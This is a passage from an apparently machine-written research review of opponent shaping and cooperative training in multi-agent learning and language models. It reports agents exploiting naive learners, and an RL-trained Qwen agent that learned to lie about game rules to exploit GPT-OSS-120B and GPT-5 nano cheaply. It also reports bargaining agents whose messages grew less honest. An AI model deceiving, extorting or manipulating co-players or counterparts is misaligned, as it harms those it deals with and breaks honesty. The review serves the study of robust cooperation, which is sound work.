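2. The agent plays the detective and updates to raise its own return.
3. The agent plays a copy of itself and updates to raise the return of both.

The gradient in step 2 has the same form as LOQA's, including the term for the agent's influence on its co-player's choices. LOQA assumes that the agent influences those choices through the co-player's action values, whereas BRS learns the influence.

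Without step 3, the agent would look for its Stackelberg strategy, which in the IPD is extortion. Aghajohari and colleagues tested this in a six-round IPD, using an exact tree search as the detective. Full BRS learned tit-for-tat, while the agent trained without step 3 learned to defect in the first round and then play tit-for-tat.

With the payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and 0, a co-player's best response to either policy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The totals over six rounds are as follows.

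| Agent's policy | Agent, against a best response | Co-player | Agent, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Defect first, then tit-for-tat | −7 | −7 | −12 |

The opening defection raises the agent's score by 1 point and lowers the co-player's by 2, but two such agents defect against each other throughout. When Aghajohari and colleagues used exact returns instead of sampled play, the version without step 3 learned a zero-determinant extortion policy.

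They also proved that in symmetric games, step 3 is equivalent to training on the sum of both agents' rewards. BRS agents therefore learn to cooperate with copies of themselves by training on shared rewards, and learn to retaliate by playing against the detective.

### What the detective's training achieved

In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the trained agents against Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations against the frozen agent before each move and picks the move with the highest expected reward. This attacker is separate from the detective, so it is an independent check.

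| Co-player | BRS | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent (average reward per step) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Constant defector (average reward per step) | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Tree search | Tree search cooperates fully | Tree search earns more by sometimes defecting |

For comparison, unconditional cooperators get 0.34 each when they play each other and −0.31 against a constant defector. Testing against the defector alone would have favoured POLA, although the tree search could exploit it.

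POLA's average covers six training runs, which produced two kinds of agent. Two runs produced agents that exploited others and could not cooperate with themselves. The other four produced agents that cooperated with themselves, but tree search and other POLA agents exploited them.

In games between BRS and POLA agents, BRS agents retaliated more consistently. POLA agents defected against a cooperating BRS agent 950 times, and the BRS agent defected on its next turn in 84% of those cases. BRS agents defected against a cooperating POLA agent 72 times, and the POLA agent retaliated in 31% of those cases.

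The tree search only approximates the best response to a frozen policy, so its failure to exploit BRS doesn't prove that BRS is safe. The detective simulates only four steps, so it would miss retaliation that takes longer, as it would on a larger grid. It also practises only on agents that have come up in training. Removing the stored agents and the noise changed the average result little in the Coin Game, though runs varied more. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that complex games may need more variety. BRS handles only two players, and each run took 48 hours on half of an A100 GPU.

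### DUOS, a learned update rule

DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) produces a rule for learning a policy, whereas BRS produces the policy itself. Lee and colleagues trained a network that outputs the change an agent should make to its policy after each match. The agent starts every new encounter with a random policy, so all its later behavior comes from the rule.

In the IPD, a match has 20 rounds and the policy depends only on the previous round. After each match, the rule receives a summary for each of the five situations the policy distinguishes (the opening move and the four possible results of the previous round). The summary gives how often the situation came up, how often the co-player then cooperated, the agent's own probability of cooperating and its average reward. The rule also receives the agent's payoff table and keeps a memory from one match to the next.

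For each situation, the rule outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the agent adds to its log-odds of cooperating, log(p / (1 − p)). If the agent starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, the largest possible increase raises that probability to 0.73, and five such increases raise it to 0.99, so a random policy can become almost deterministic within a few matches.

Lee and colleagues train the rule on lifetimes of 100 matches. They add random noise to its outputs and reinforce the changes that lead to higher payoffs later in the lifetime. They play four lifetimes from the same starting policies and compare the later payoff in each with the average of the other three. If the later payoffs are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.0, the changes in the fourth lifetime get a credit of 3.0 − 2.2 = +0.8 and those in the first get 2.0 − 2.53 = −0.53. Like M-FOS, the method never differentiates through the co-player's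 learning.

The objective rewards speed by averaging the agent's payoff over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. Each of the first ten matches therefore counts about 16 times as much as a match in the second half of the lifetime.

### Six rounds of exploiters

Training has a base stage and then six rounds in which exploiters join the pool.

| Co-player | Base stage | Exploiter rounds |
|---|---|---|
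| Copy of the rule | 40% | 30% |
| Naive learner | 40% | 25% |
| Fixed strategies | 20% | 15% |
| Exploiters | None | 30% |

In the base stage, half of the fixed strategies almost always cooperate and half almost always defect. Later rounds use a wider set that includes tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov. In self-play, each copy's reward is the average of both copies' payoffs, so DUOS also relies on shared rewards to learn to cooperate with copies of itself, though it no longer needs them after training.

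Each exploiter round follows a scheme adapted from an older method called Policy Space Response Oracles.

1. Lee and colleagues freeze the rule and train a new exploiter to earn as much as possible over a whole lifetime against it. The exploiter sees the agent's current policy before choosing its own for the next match.
2. They play all the exploiters so far against all earlier versions of the rule. From the results, they compute the mixture of exploiters that does most to hold down even the best of those versions.
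3. They train the rule for 200 more steps, drawing exploiters from this mixture.

In matching pennies, the exploiter gains whatever the agent loses. In the IPD, however, step 2 can favour an exploiter that hurts the agent badly but gains little itself, so the mixture doesn't necessarily consist of the attacks that benefit the exploiter most.

Going by the listed settings, training the rule in the IPD takes about 2 billion rounds of play, and training the six exploiters to look for its weaknesses takes about 7 billion more.

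### How DUOS behaves in the IPD

Lee and colleagues tested DUOS over lifetimes of 50 matches, or 1,000 rounds, with Press and Dyson's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection).

Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over their lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Agents from different training runs did about as well together, so cooperation didn't depend on habits developed within a single run. All the runs used the same training recipe, though, so agents from different designers might do worse.

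When DUOS played against a naive learner, both agents cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the lifetime, DUOS averaged a payoff of 3.96 per round and the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than it would have got from mutual defection.

DUOS gets these results by changing its policy as the learner changes, much as M-FOS does, rather than by following a fixed extortion policy. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS averaged 1.42. Training against exploiters evidently doesn't stop an agent from exploiting weaker learners.

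Lee and colleagues also trained a variant only in self-play. Starting from random policies, two copies reached full cooperation by the ninth or tenth match, after at most 200 rounds. That is very fast, although the variant had already trained on 256,000 lifetimes. It never played against a defector in training, and both copies always shared their payoffs equally, so training put little pressure on it to learn to defend itself. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how exploitable it was.

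### How much the exploiters helped

To measure exploitability, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the finished rule. They then took the exploiter's reward and subtracted the reward a reference strategy gets against the same rule. The reference strategy is tit-for-tat in the IPD and choosing heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies.

| Game | Before the exploiter rounds | After | Runs that improved |
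|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | 10 of 10 |
| IPD | 0.106 | 0.078 | 3 of 5 |

In matching pennies, the extra training reduced the exploiter's share of wins from about 69% to 57%. A player that tossed a fair coin every time would hold the exploiter to 50%, so DUOS remains exploitable. DUOS lost to M-FOS and SHAPER before the extra training but beat both afterwards, though it beat SHAPER only narrowly.

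The IPD results show no clear benefit. The average change was −0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.114 to +0.057. Before the extra training, the exploiter earned only about a tenth of a point more than tit-for-tat, which left little room for improvement.

This measure can also miss large losses because it is based on the exploiter's gain, not the agent's loss. For example, if tit-for-tat earns 3 against an agent and an exploiter earns 3.08, the exploitability is 0.08. The exploiter could earn 3.08 by defecting in 4% of rounds against an agent that always cooperates, and the agent would still get 2.88. The exploiter could also earn 3.08 by always defecting against an agent that cooperates 52% of the time, and that agent would get only 0.48.

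### The five-game tournament

Lee and colleagues then held round-robin tournaments in five games. Each method's score is its average reward against all the other methods, excluding matches against copies of itself. To combine results across games, they rescaled each game's scores so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Four methods played all five games.

| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Average |
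|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.391 |

DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the IPD, whereas M-FOS and SHAPER trained for each game. DUOS's lead over SHAPER is modest, since its 95% interval (0.78 to 0.85) touches SHAPER's (0.64 to 0.78).

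The rescaling gives small differences in some games a lot of weight. In Chicken, all the raw scores lay between 1.34 and 1.56, so M-FOS's rescaled score of zero means it earned 0.22 less per round than the winner. The rescaled scores also depend on which methods enter. SHAPER joined the Chicken and Stag Hunt tournaments after Lee and colleagues had computed the first results. Adding it raised the naive learner's five-game average from 0.25 to 0.39, although the naive learner hadn't changed.

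The methods also had unequal access to information. In the four games other than the Coin Game, they received the following.

| Method | Information about the co-player |
|---|---|
| DUOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG | Its moves |
| LOLA, POLA | Its moves and payoffs, with an assumed learning rule |
| M-FOS, naive learner | Its exact policy after each match |
| Reciprocator | Its exact policy, its payoffs and 2,048 practice matches per update |

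DUOS won with less information than most of its rivals, but it had an advantage in training. It had trained against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and exploiters, whereas the M-FOS and SHAPER entrants had trained only against naive learners. Some of DUOS's lead may therefore come from its more varied training, and the tournament can't separate this from the benefit of learning an update rule.

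In the Coin Game, DUOS lost its ability to shape others. There are too many states for the rule to adjust each one, so it can only multiply the ordinary policy gradient by a number between −1 and 1. It learned to keep that number between 0.99 and 1.00, which makes DUOS a naive learner. DUOS still came first among the entrants in Coin Game self-play, but it scored only about 0.014 points per step, barely above the zero expected for two greedy agents.

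### Methods that failed to reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether they could reproduce the results in each method's original paper. They set almost all the pass marks in advance. LOQA and Advantage Alignment both failed the check on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they left both out of the tournament.

LOQA learned the published policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper, and in none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. It had no released code for the IPD, and its paper didn't give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. Because of the shared code, the two methods' failures may have the same cause, and a missing detail could explain either. The failures make the published IPD results less certain, especially any claim about how reliably a single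 run succeeds. They don't contradict the two methods' results in the Coin Game or other larger environments, which Lee and colleagues didn't try to reproduce.

COALA-PG has no released code either. A reconstruction learned to shape naive learners, as reported, but did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in mixed groups. Lee and colleagues could therefore enter only a version trained against naive learners, and it came last in the IPD. The theory that mutual extortion leads to cooperation also has support from Weis and colleagues, who found a similar effect with other algorithms.

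Two entrants also had problems. SHAPER narrowly missed its pass mark in the IPD. The Reciprocator failed all eight runs with the formula in its paper but passed all eight with its released code. Lee and colleagues used the released code in the tournament.

### Why the rankings disagree

The IPD tournament had nine entrants, so each played the other eight. The table compares six of them on three measures. Self-play scores run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best.

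| Method | Average reward | Pairings won | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 2 of 8 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 3 of 8 | 0.43 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 5 of 8 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 8 of 8 | 0.01 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 1 of 8 | 0.03 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 0 of 8 | 0.62 |

M-FOS earned more than its co-player in every pairing but finished fourth on average reward, while DUOS won only two pairings and finished first. M-FOS beat SHAPER 1.42 to 1.35, although both could have earned 3. DUOS lost to LOLA 2.58 to 2.76 but still earned much more than M-FOS did in beating SHAPER. Counting wins in a social dilemma favours the wrong behaviour, because a constant defector never earns less than its co-player over a match and tit-for-tat never earns more.

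A high average can also come from exploiting weak co-players. DUOS scored 3.96 against the naive learner, far more than against any other co-player. Without games against the naive learner, DUOS's average falls to 1.93 and LOLA's to 1.83, so DUOS still leads, but by half as much.

Self-play scores measure only how well a method does when paired with copies of itself. The Reciprocator did well by this measure but lost all eight pairings, including one against the naive learner by 1.08 to 1.93. Zhou and colleagues had found almost equal scores for that pairing, but the tournament used different payoffs and counted every match, including those before the agents had adapted. The result still weakens the case that the Reciprocator resists exploitation, although it earned more than the mutual defection payoff against every co-player.

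In Stag Hunt, DUOS beat every other entrant head to head but came fifth of seven overall. A player can earn more than its co-player only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, in which case it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, and the other methods did this more often.

Lee and colleagues measured exploitability only for versions of DUOS, so M-FOS and SHAPER cannot be ranked by it. Still, their comparison in Chicken shows how far exploitability can diverge from the average score. It covered six methods, not including SHAPER, and used a rule trained in Chicken instead of the one learned in the IPD.

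| | Rule from the IPD | Rule trained in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Rank | 1 | 3 |
| Exploitability | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| DUOS's reward against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS's average reward | 1.60 | 2.31 |

M-FOS drives straight. The rule trained in the IPD doesn't swerve either, so the two usually crash and both get almost nothing. The rule trained in Chicken swerves, which earns it more but also rewards M-FOS for driving straight. This is why DUOS drops to third place despite its higher score. The rule trained in Chicken has the better average, but it is also far easier to exploit, because an exploiter can drive straight just as M-FOS does.

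Neither rule is better in every setting. As with extortion in the IPD, refusing helps an agent only if others may change their behaviour, or their choice of agent, in response. Several entrants scored badly against each other because neither would give way. M-FOS and SHAPER, both trained only against naive learners that give way, averaged 0.06 and 0.26 when they played each other in Chicken. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they paired the same two methods in their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma.

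### Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners

Agents that do well with their training partners can fail with other partners, even when their interests don't conflict. *NestRL* (2026) studied agents meant to work in teams with people. Agents trained with partners that never adapt succeeded 95% of the time with such partners, but much less often with partners that adapted to them. Every method tested did better with adaptive partners when its training included them.

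"Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", a project at New York University, aimed to combine fast adaptation with protection against exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for the project, which ran from 2024 to 2025. The plan was to build a varied population of capable strategies that an agent can learn from only a few interactions. The agent would favour strategies with short descriptions, which should be easier to learn and coordinate on.

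In the IPD, identifying a co-player's strategy can take longer when there are more possible strategies. The co-player has only two possible moves each round, so telling 1,024 deterministic strategies apart can take ten rounds or more, while eight might take only three. Learning quickly can also conflict with safety. An agent could defect once to see whether its partner retaliates, but if the partner plays grim trigger, that one defection ends cooperation for good.

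The researchers planned to test their agents in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which countries gain points by keeping their armies small, which also makes them easier to attack. They wanted to see whether an agent could form stable coalitions with unknown partners and withstand exploitative strategies. The game is suited to testing resistance to exploitation because its original experiments included some countries playing as exploiters.

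The project has no known published results. The foundation's grant list, last updated in July 2025, includes no outputs from it, and the publication list of Emerge Lab, Vinitsky's research group, had no paper on the subject in September 2025. It therefore remains untested in this setting whether a preference for simple strategies makes agents adapt faster, and whether it also makes them easier for an exploiter to predict.

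## Cooperative training of language models

Most of the agents in the previous sections learned from random starting policies. A language model starts with habits learned from human text, which is full of cooperation, promises and retaliation. Those habits aren't strong enough to make the algorithms in those sections unnecessary. Many models defect when told to maximise their own score, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes them greedier.

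### How cooperative models are before this training

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), conventional language models cooperated about as well as people in a public goods game, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by contributing nothing. Models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not find this difference in *CoopEval*. They told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas, and five defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. The sixth and oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but mostly withheld its contribution in the public goods game.

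Repeating the games raised the models' average payoff from 0.07 in one-shot games to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation. The average was only 0.32 when each model met a new co-player every round and could see that co-player's record.

Newer models differ in how closely they follow their own incentives. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave agents the option of giving up a sure reward of 0.35 and paying a fee to uncover a fact that another agent needs. With a fee of 0.1, an agent that helps loses 0.45 and the team gains 1, so helping raises the agent's own payoff only if its share of the team's gain is above 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this threshold and always helped when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of cases where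 this lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. Yet in the full game, without scripted partners, Fable 5 helped only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, so helping in one set-up doesn't show that a model will help in another.

Training a text predictor to be an assistant doesn't teach it to cooperate either. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven open models: the base model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see the previous 40. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated in about 54% of their decisions, the fine-tuned models in 14% and the final models in 10%. The base models' rate barely changed when cooperation became less rewarding, so it may reflect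 nearly random choice more than a tendency to cooperate.

A model can also have a high cooperation rate without reciprocating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) sorts models by how often they cooperate after a co-player cooperates and after it defects, with one category for models that cooperate more after defection than after cooperation. *SODE* (2026) found little sign that instruction-tuned models adjust their cooperation to the co-player's strategy. A reminder about the long run could help, and in one case it kept cooperation high with a generous co-player, while cooperation with an extortionate one still collapsed.

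### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to maximise their own rewards in three ten-round games. One was the IPD with Press and Dyson's payoffs. Its moves were renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recall what they had read about the game. Another, Split No-Comm, was a text version of the Negotiation Game.

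They designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, to make communication necessary. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

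Suppose Alice draws rock and Bob draws scissors. If they tell each other the truth, they know that the coins are worth more to Alice. She asks for ten and he asks for none, so she earns 100 points and he earns 0. If Bob also asks for ten, each gets five coins, which earns Alice 50 points instead of 100 and Bob 5 instead of 0. The game then reveals both hands and both requests, so Alice can retaliate when Bob next has the winning hand. Each player wins half the hands on average, so each averages 50 points per round if they cooperate honestly and 27.5 if both always ask for ten.

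Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the IPD, all of them started with more than the mutual defection payoff but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before returning to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents usually told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

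A bargaining experiment in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The experiment trained Qwen3-8B to buy and sell goods. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and any price between them benefits both. When only one side trained, prices moved sharply in that side's favour and its messages became less honest. One set of trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. When a single model trained against itself in both roles, it closed fewer deals than the untrained model, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not learn to reciprocate from one deal to the next.

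### Advantage Alignment for language models

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which multiplies an agent's past advantages by its co-player's current advantage. They changed the method in two ways to suit a language model.

The main one is how the agent estimates advantages. The small-network version uses critics, which are often unstable in language model training. A common alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average. In a conversation, though, the prompt contains everything the players have written so far, so almost every round of every game has a different prompt. Sampling several continuations from each would take too much compute.

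Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games with the same random seed, so that the players draw the same hands in each. The advantage in a round is the agent's return from that round onwards minus the average return from the same round in the other games of the group. If the hands differed between games, an agent that drew more winning hands would seem to have played better. Suppose four games give returns of 240, 210, 180 and 150 from round 3 onwards. The agent's advantage in that round is 240 − 180 = +60 in the best game and 150 − 210 = −60 in the worst. Every token the agent writes in a round, whether in its message or its request, gets the same advantage.

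The agent also trains against earlier versions of itself, which are kept in a buffer and serve as its co-player in about half of the games. Storing them takes little space because training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model.

As with small networks, only training requires both agents' rewards. After training, the agent is an ordinary language model that sees its own hand, the messages and the results of past rounds.

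The table shows the average reward per round in self-play when the researchers removed one component at a time, over three runs each.

| Version | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No groups with a shared seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
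| Mutual greed, for comparison | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in all three games, even with the buffer. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by varying the co-players, but the earlier versions of one agent in the buffer probably vary much less than random strategies do. The buffer mattered most in Split No-Comm, and the shared seeds mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands make returns noisy.

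The weight of the added term, β, also needed tuning. The agents stayed greedy if it was too small, and if it was too large they could increase the term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 in the IPD, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

A training run in Trust-and-Split took 48 hours on one H100 GPU, the same as ordinary training. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so training took about 64 hours per successful run on average. If each of roughly 1,400 updates used the listed batch of 64 games, a run involved about 900,000 rounds, compared with 460 million for LOQA's small network in the much simpler IPD. The language model could already read the rules and write a sensible request, so it had much less to learn.

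### Scores against cooperative and greedy agents

For Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues used ordinary training to produce greedy agents and trained on the sum of both players' rewards to produce unconditional cooperators. The scores are per-round averages over eight training runs.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
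| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The self-play average of 41.6 includes the two failed runs. If those earned 27.5, the six successful ones averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

Against a greedy co-player, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 1.3 points less per round than two greedy agents earn against each other, and the co-player earned 2.5 more. They are still slightly exploitable by that baseline, but the greedy agent would have earned 11.6 points more if it had also used Advantage Alignment. The result was similar in Split No-Comm, where a greedy co-player earned 86.5 against an Advantage Alignment agent, while two Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 each. In the small-network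 Negotiation Game, a greedy co-player did almost as well as one that switched to Advantage Alignment, so the language-model agents give others a much stronger reason to cooperate.

They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 against a cooperator's 102.7.

A simpler option is to tell an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues tried this with prompts that explained what counted as cooperation and defection. It worked in the IPD but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

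### Training an exploiter against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new Qwen agent against each of several frozen models in Trust-and-Split. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards kept widening.

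Among other tactics, the learner lied about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In an example from the paper, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and never considered that the other player might be deceiving it. A learner trained against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, found the same trick after about 150 updates, though this test was run only once. The run took about 56 hours on one GPU and $300 in OpenAI fees, so an individual could carry out this kind of attack.

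The same kind of learner failed to exploit frozen Advantage Alignment agents. Over eight runs, it learned to cooperate with them instead, because they punished greedy play. This is the most direct evidence that a language model can learn to resist exploitation by a co-player trained against it.

The test leaves out several kinds of exploiter. The learner improved by gradient steps from one starting model, so a stronger model, or a search over many different messages, might find arguments that this learner missed. The study doesn't show whether the agents recognise false claims or give messages little weight. A perfect exploiter would also act greedily in the last round, when it can't be punished. If it held the losing hand, it would gain 5 points and the agent would lose 50. The researchers also didn't let the Advantage Alignment agent keep learning during the attack, so they didn't test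 whether an exploiter could influence what the agent learns.

The study tested GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, both from 2025, but not their successors or either model at a higher reasoning effort. The defence also may not transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 updates and the model's answers became malformed.

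### Language models that steer another model's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* studies the case in which the victim keeps learning. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted SHAPER, the single-network successor to M-FOS, to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. SHAPER stores its memory of earlier matches in the hidden state of a recurrent network. Gemma has no recurrent network, so their version, ShapeLLM, puts that memory in the prompt as the last pair of moves and a count of each outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

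Each training trial has five matches of 20 rounds. The co-player, another copy of Gemma, updates with PPO after every match. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over all five matches. Each move is a single token, and the players can't exchange messages.

After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives the average reward per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
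|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this IPD, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The co-player therefore cooperated in almost every round while the shaper defected. The co-player would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. It probably didn't learn this because it almost never defected, so it had almost no experience of what defection earns.

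The shaper also brought about good outcomes when they benefited it. In Stag Hunt, where the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its co-player, every pair with a shaper hunted stag, while nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led its co-player to mutual cooperation only after the researchers changed its payoffs, as described earlier.

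Extra information alone didn't explain the shaper's success. When the researchers gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current match, play still ended in mutual defection in the IPD. But they tested only one small model, and every shaper faced a naive learner rather than another shaper or an Advantage Alignment agent.

### How far the results apply to deployed agents

Most deployed models keep their parameters fixed during a conversation. ShapeLLM's attack works by changing what a co-player learns between matches, so it threatens such a model only if its owner later trains it on those conversations. A fixed model can still adapt to what it reads, and Weis and colleagues found that this adaptation made small sequence models vulnerable to extortion within a single game. An attacker can also practice more easily against a fixed model, as the GPT-5 nano experiment showed. The frozen-agent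 test is therefore more relevant to these models.

Hidden rewards are less of an obstacle during training than afterwards. A developer that trains an agent against copies of itself knows both sides' rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) pursues a method for agents that learn only from their own reward and a model of the co-player, which would make it possible to train with other people's agents too. After training, hidden rewards can make lies hard to detect. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so each player finds out whether the other lied. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining game, as in most real negotiations, nobody has to reveal the price they would have accepted, so an agent may not be able to tell a lie from an honest difference in values and may not know when to punish.

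Both training studies also used short games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds and in 21% when it saw the last 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the decline came mainly from the history's content, not its length. One old defection can keep prompting retaliation while it remains visible. In *Coopshift*, extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in the final versions.

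Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about future payoffs. When the model could see 80 past rounds, this raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. But 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative move, and the fine-tuned model played against copies of itself, so it may simply have become more generous, which would make it easier to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents haven't faced histories this long, so it is unclear whether they would keep forgiving after a long, partly hostile exchange.

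Neither training study included more than two players. Advantage Alignment has worked with up to ten small networks, but with several co-players an agent can punish the wrong one. A language model could in principle tell from the conversation who did what, but only if training rewards it for doing so.

Designers of a shared platform can also change the rules instead of the agents. When Tewolde and colleagues let models propose and vote on binding contracts that attach payments to each action, average payoffs rose to 0.80 on their scale, compared with 0.59 for repetition. Letting the models delegate their decisions to a mediator with a published plan gave 0.70. The tests included a three-player public goods game, and the models needed no extra training. Both methods require someone with the power to enforce the contract or carry out the mediator's plan, which agents with different owners may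 not have.
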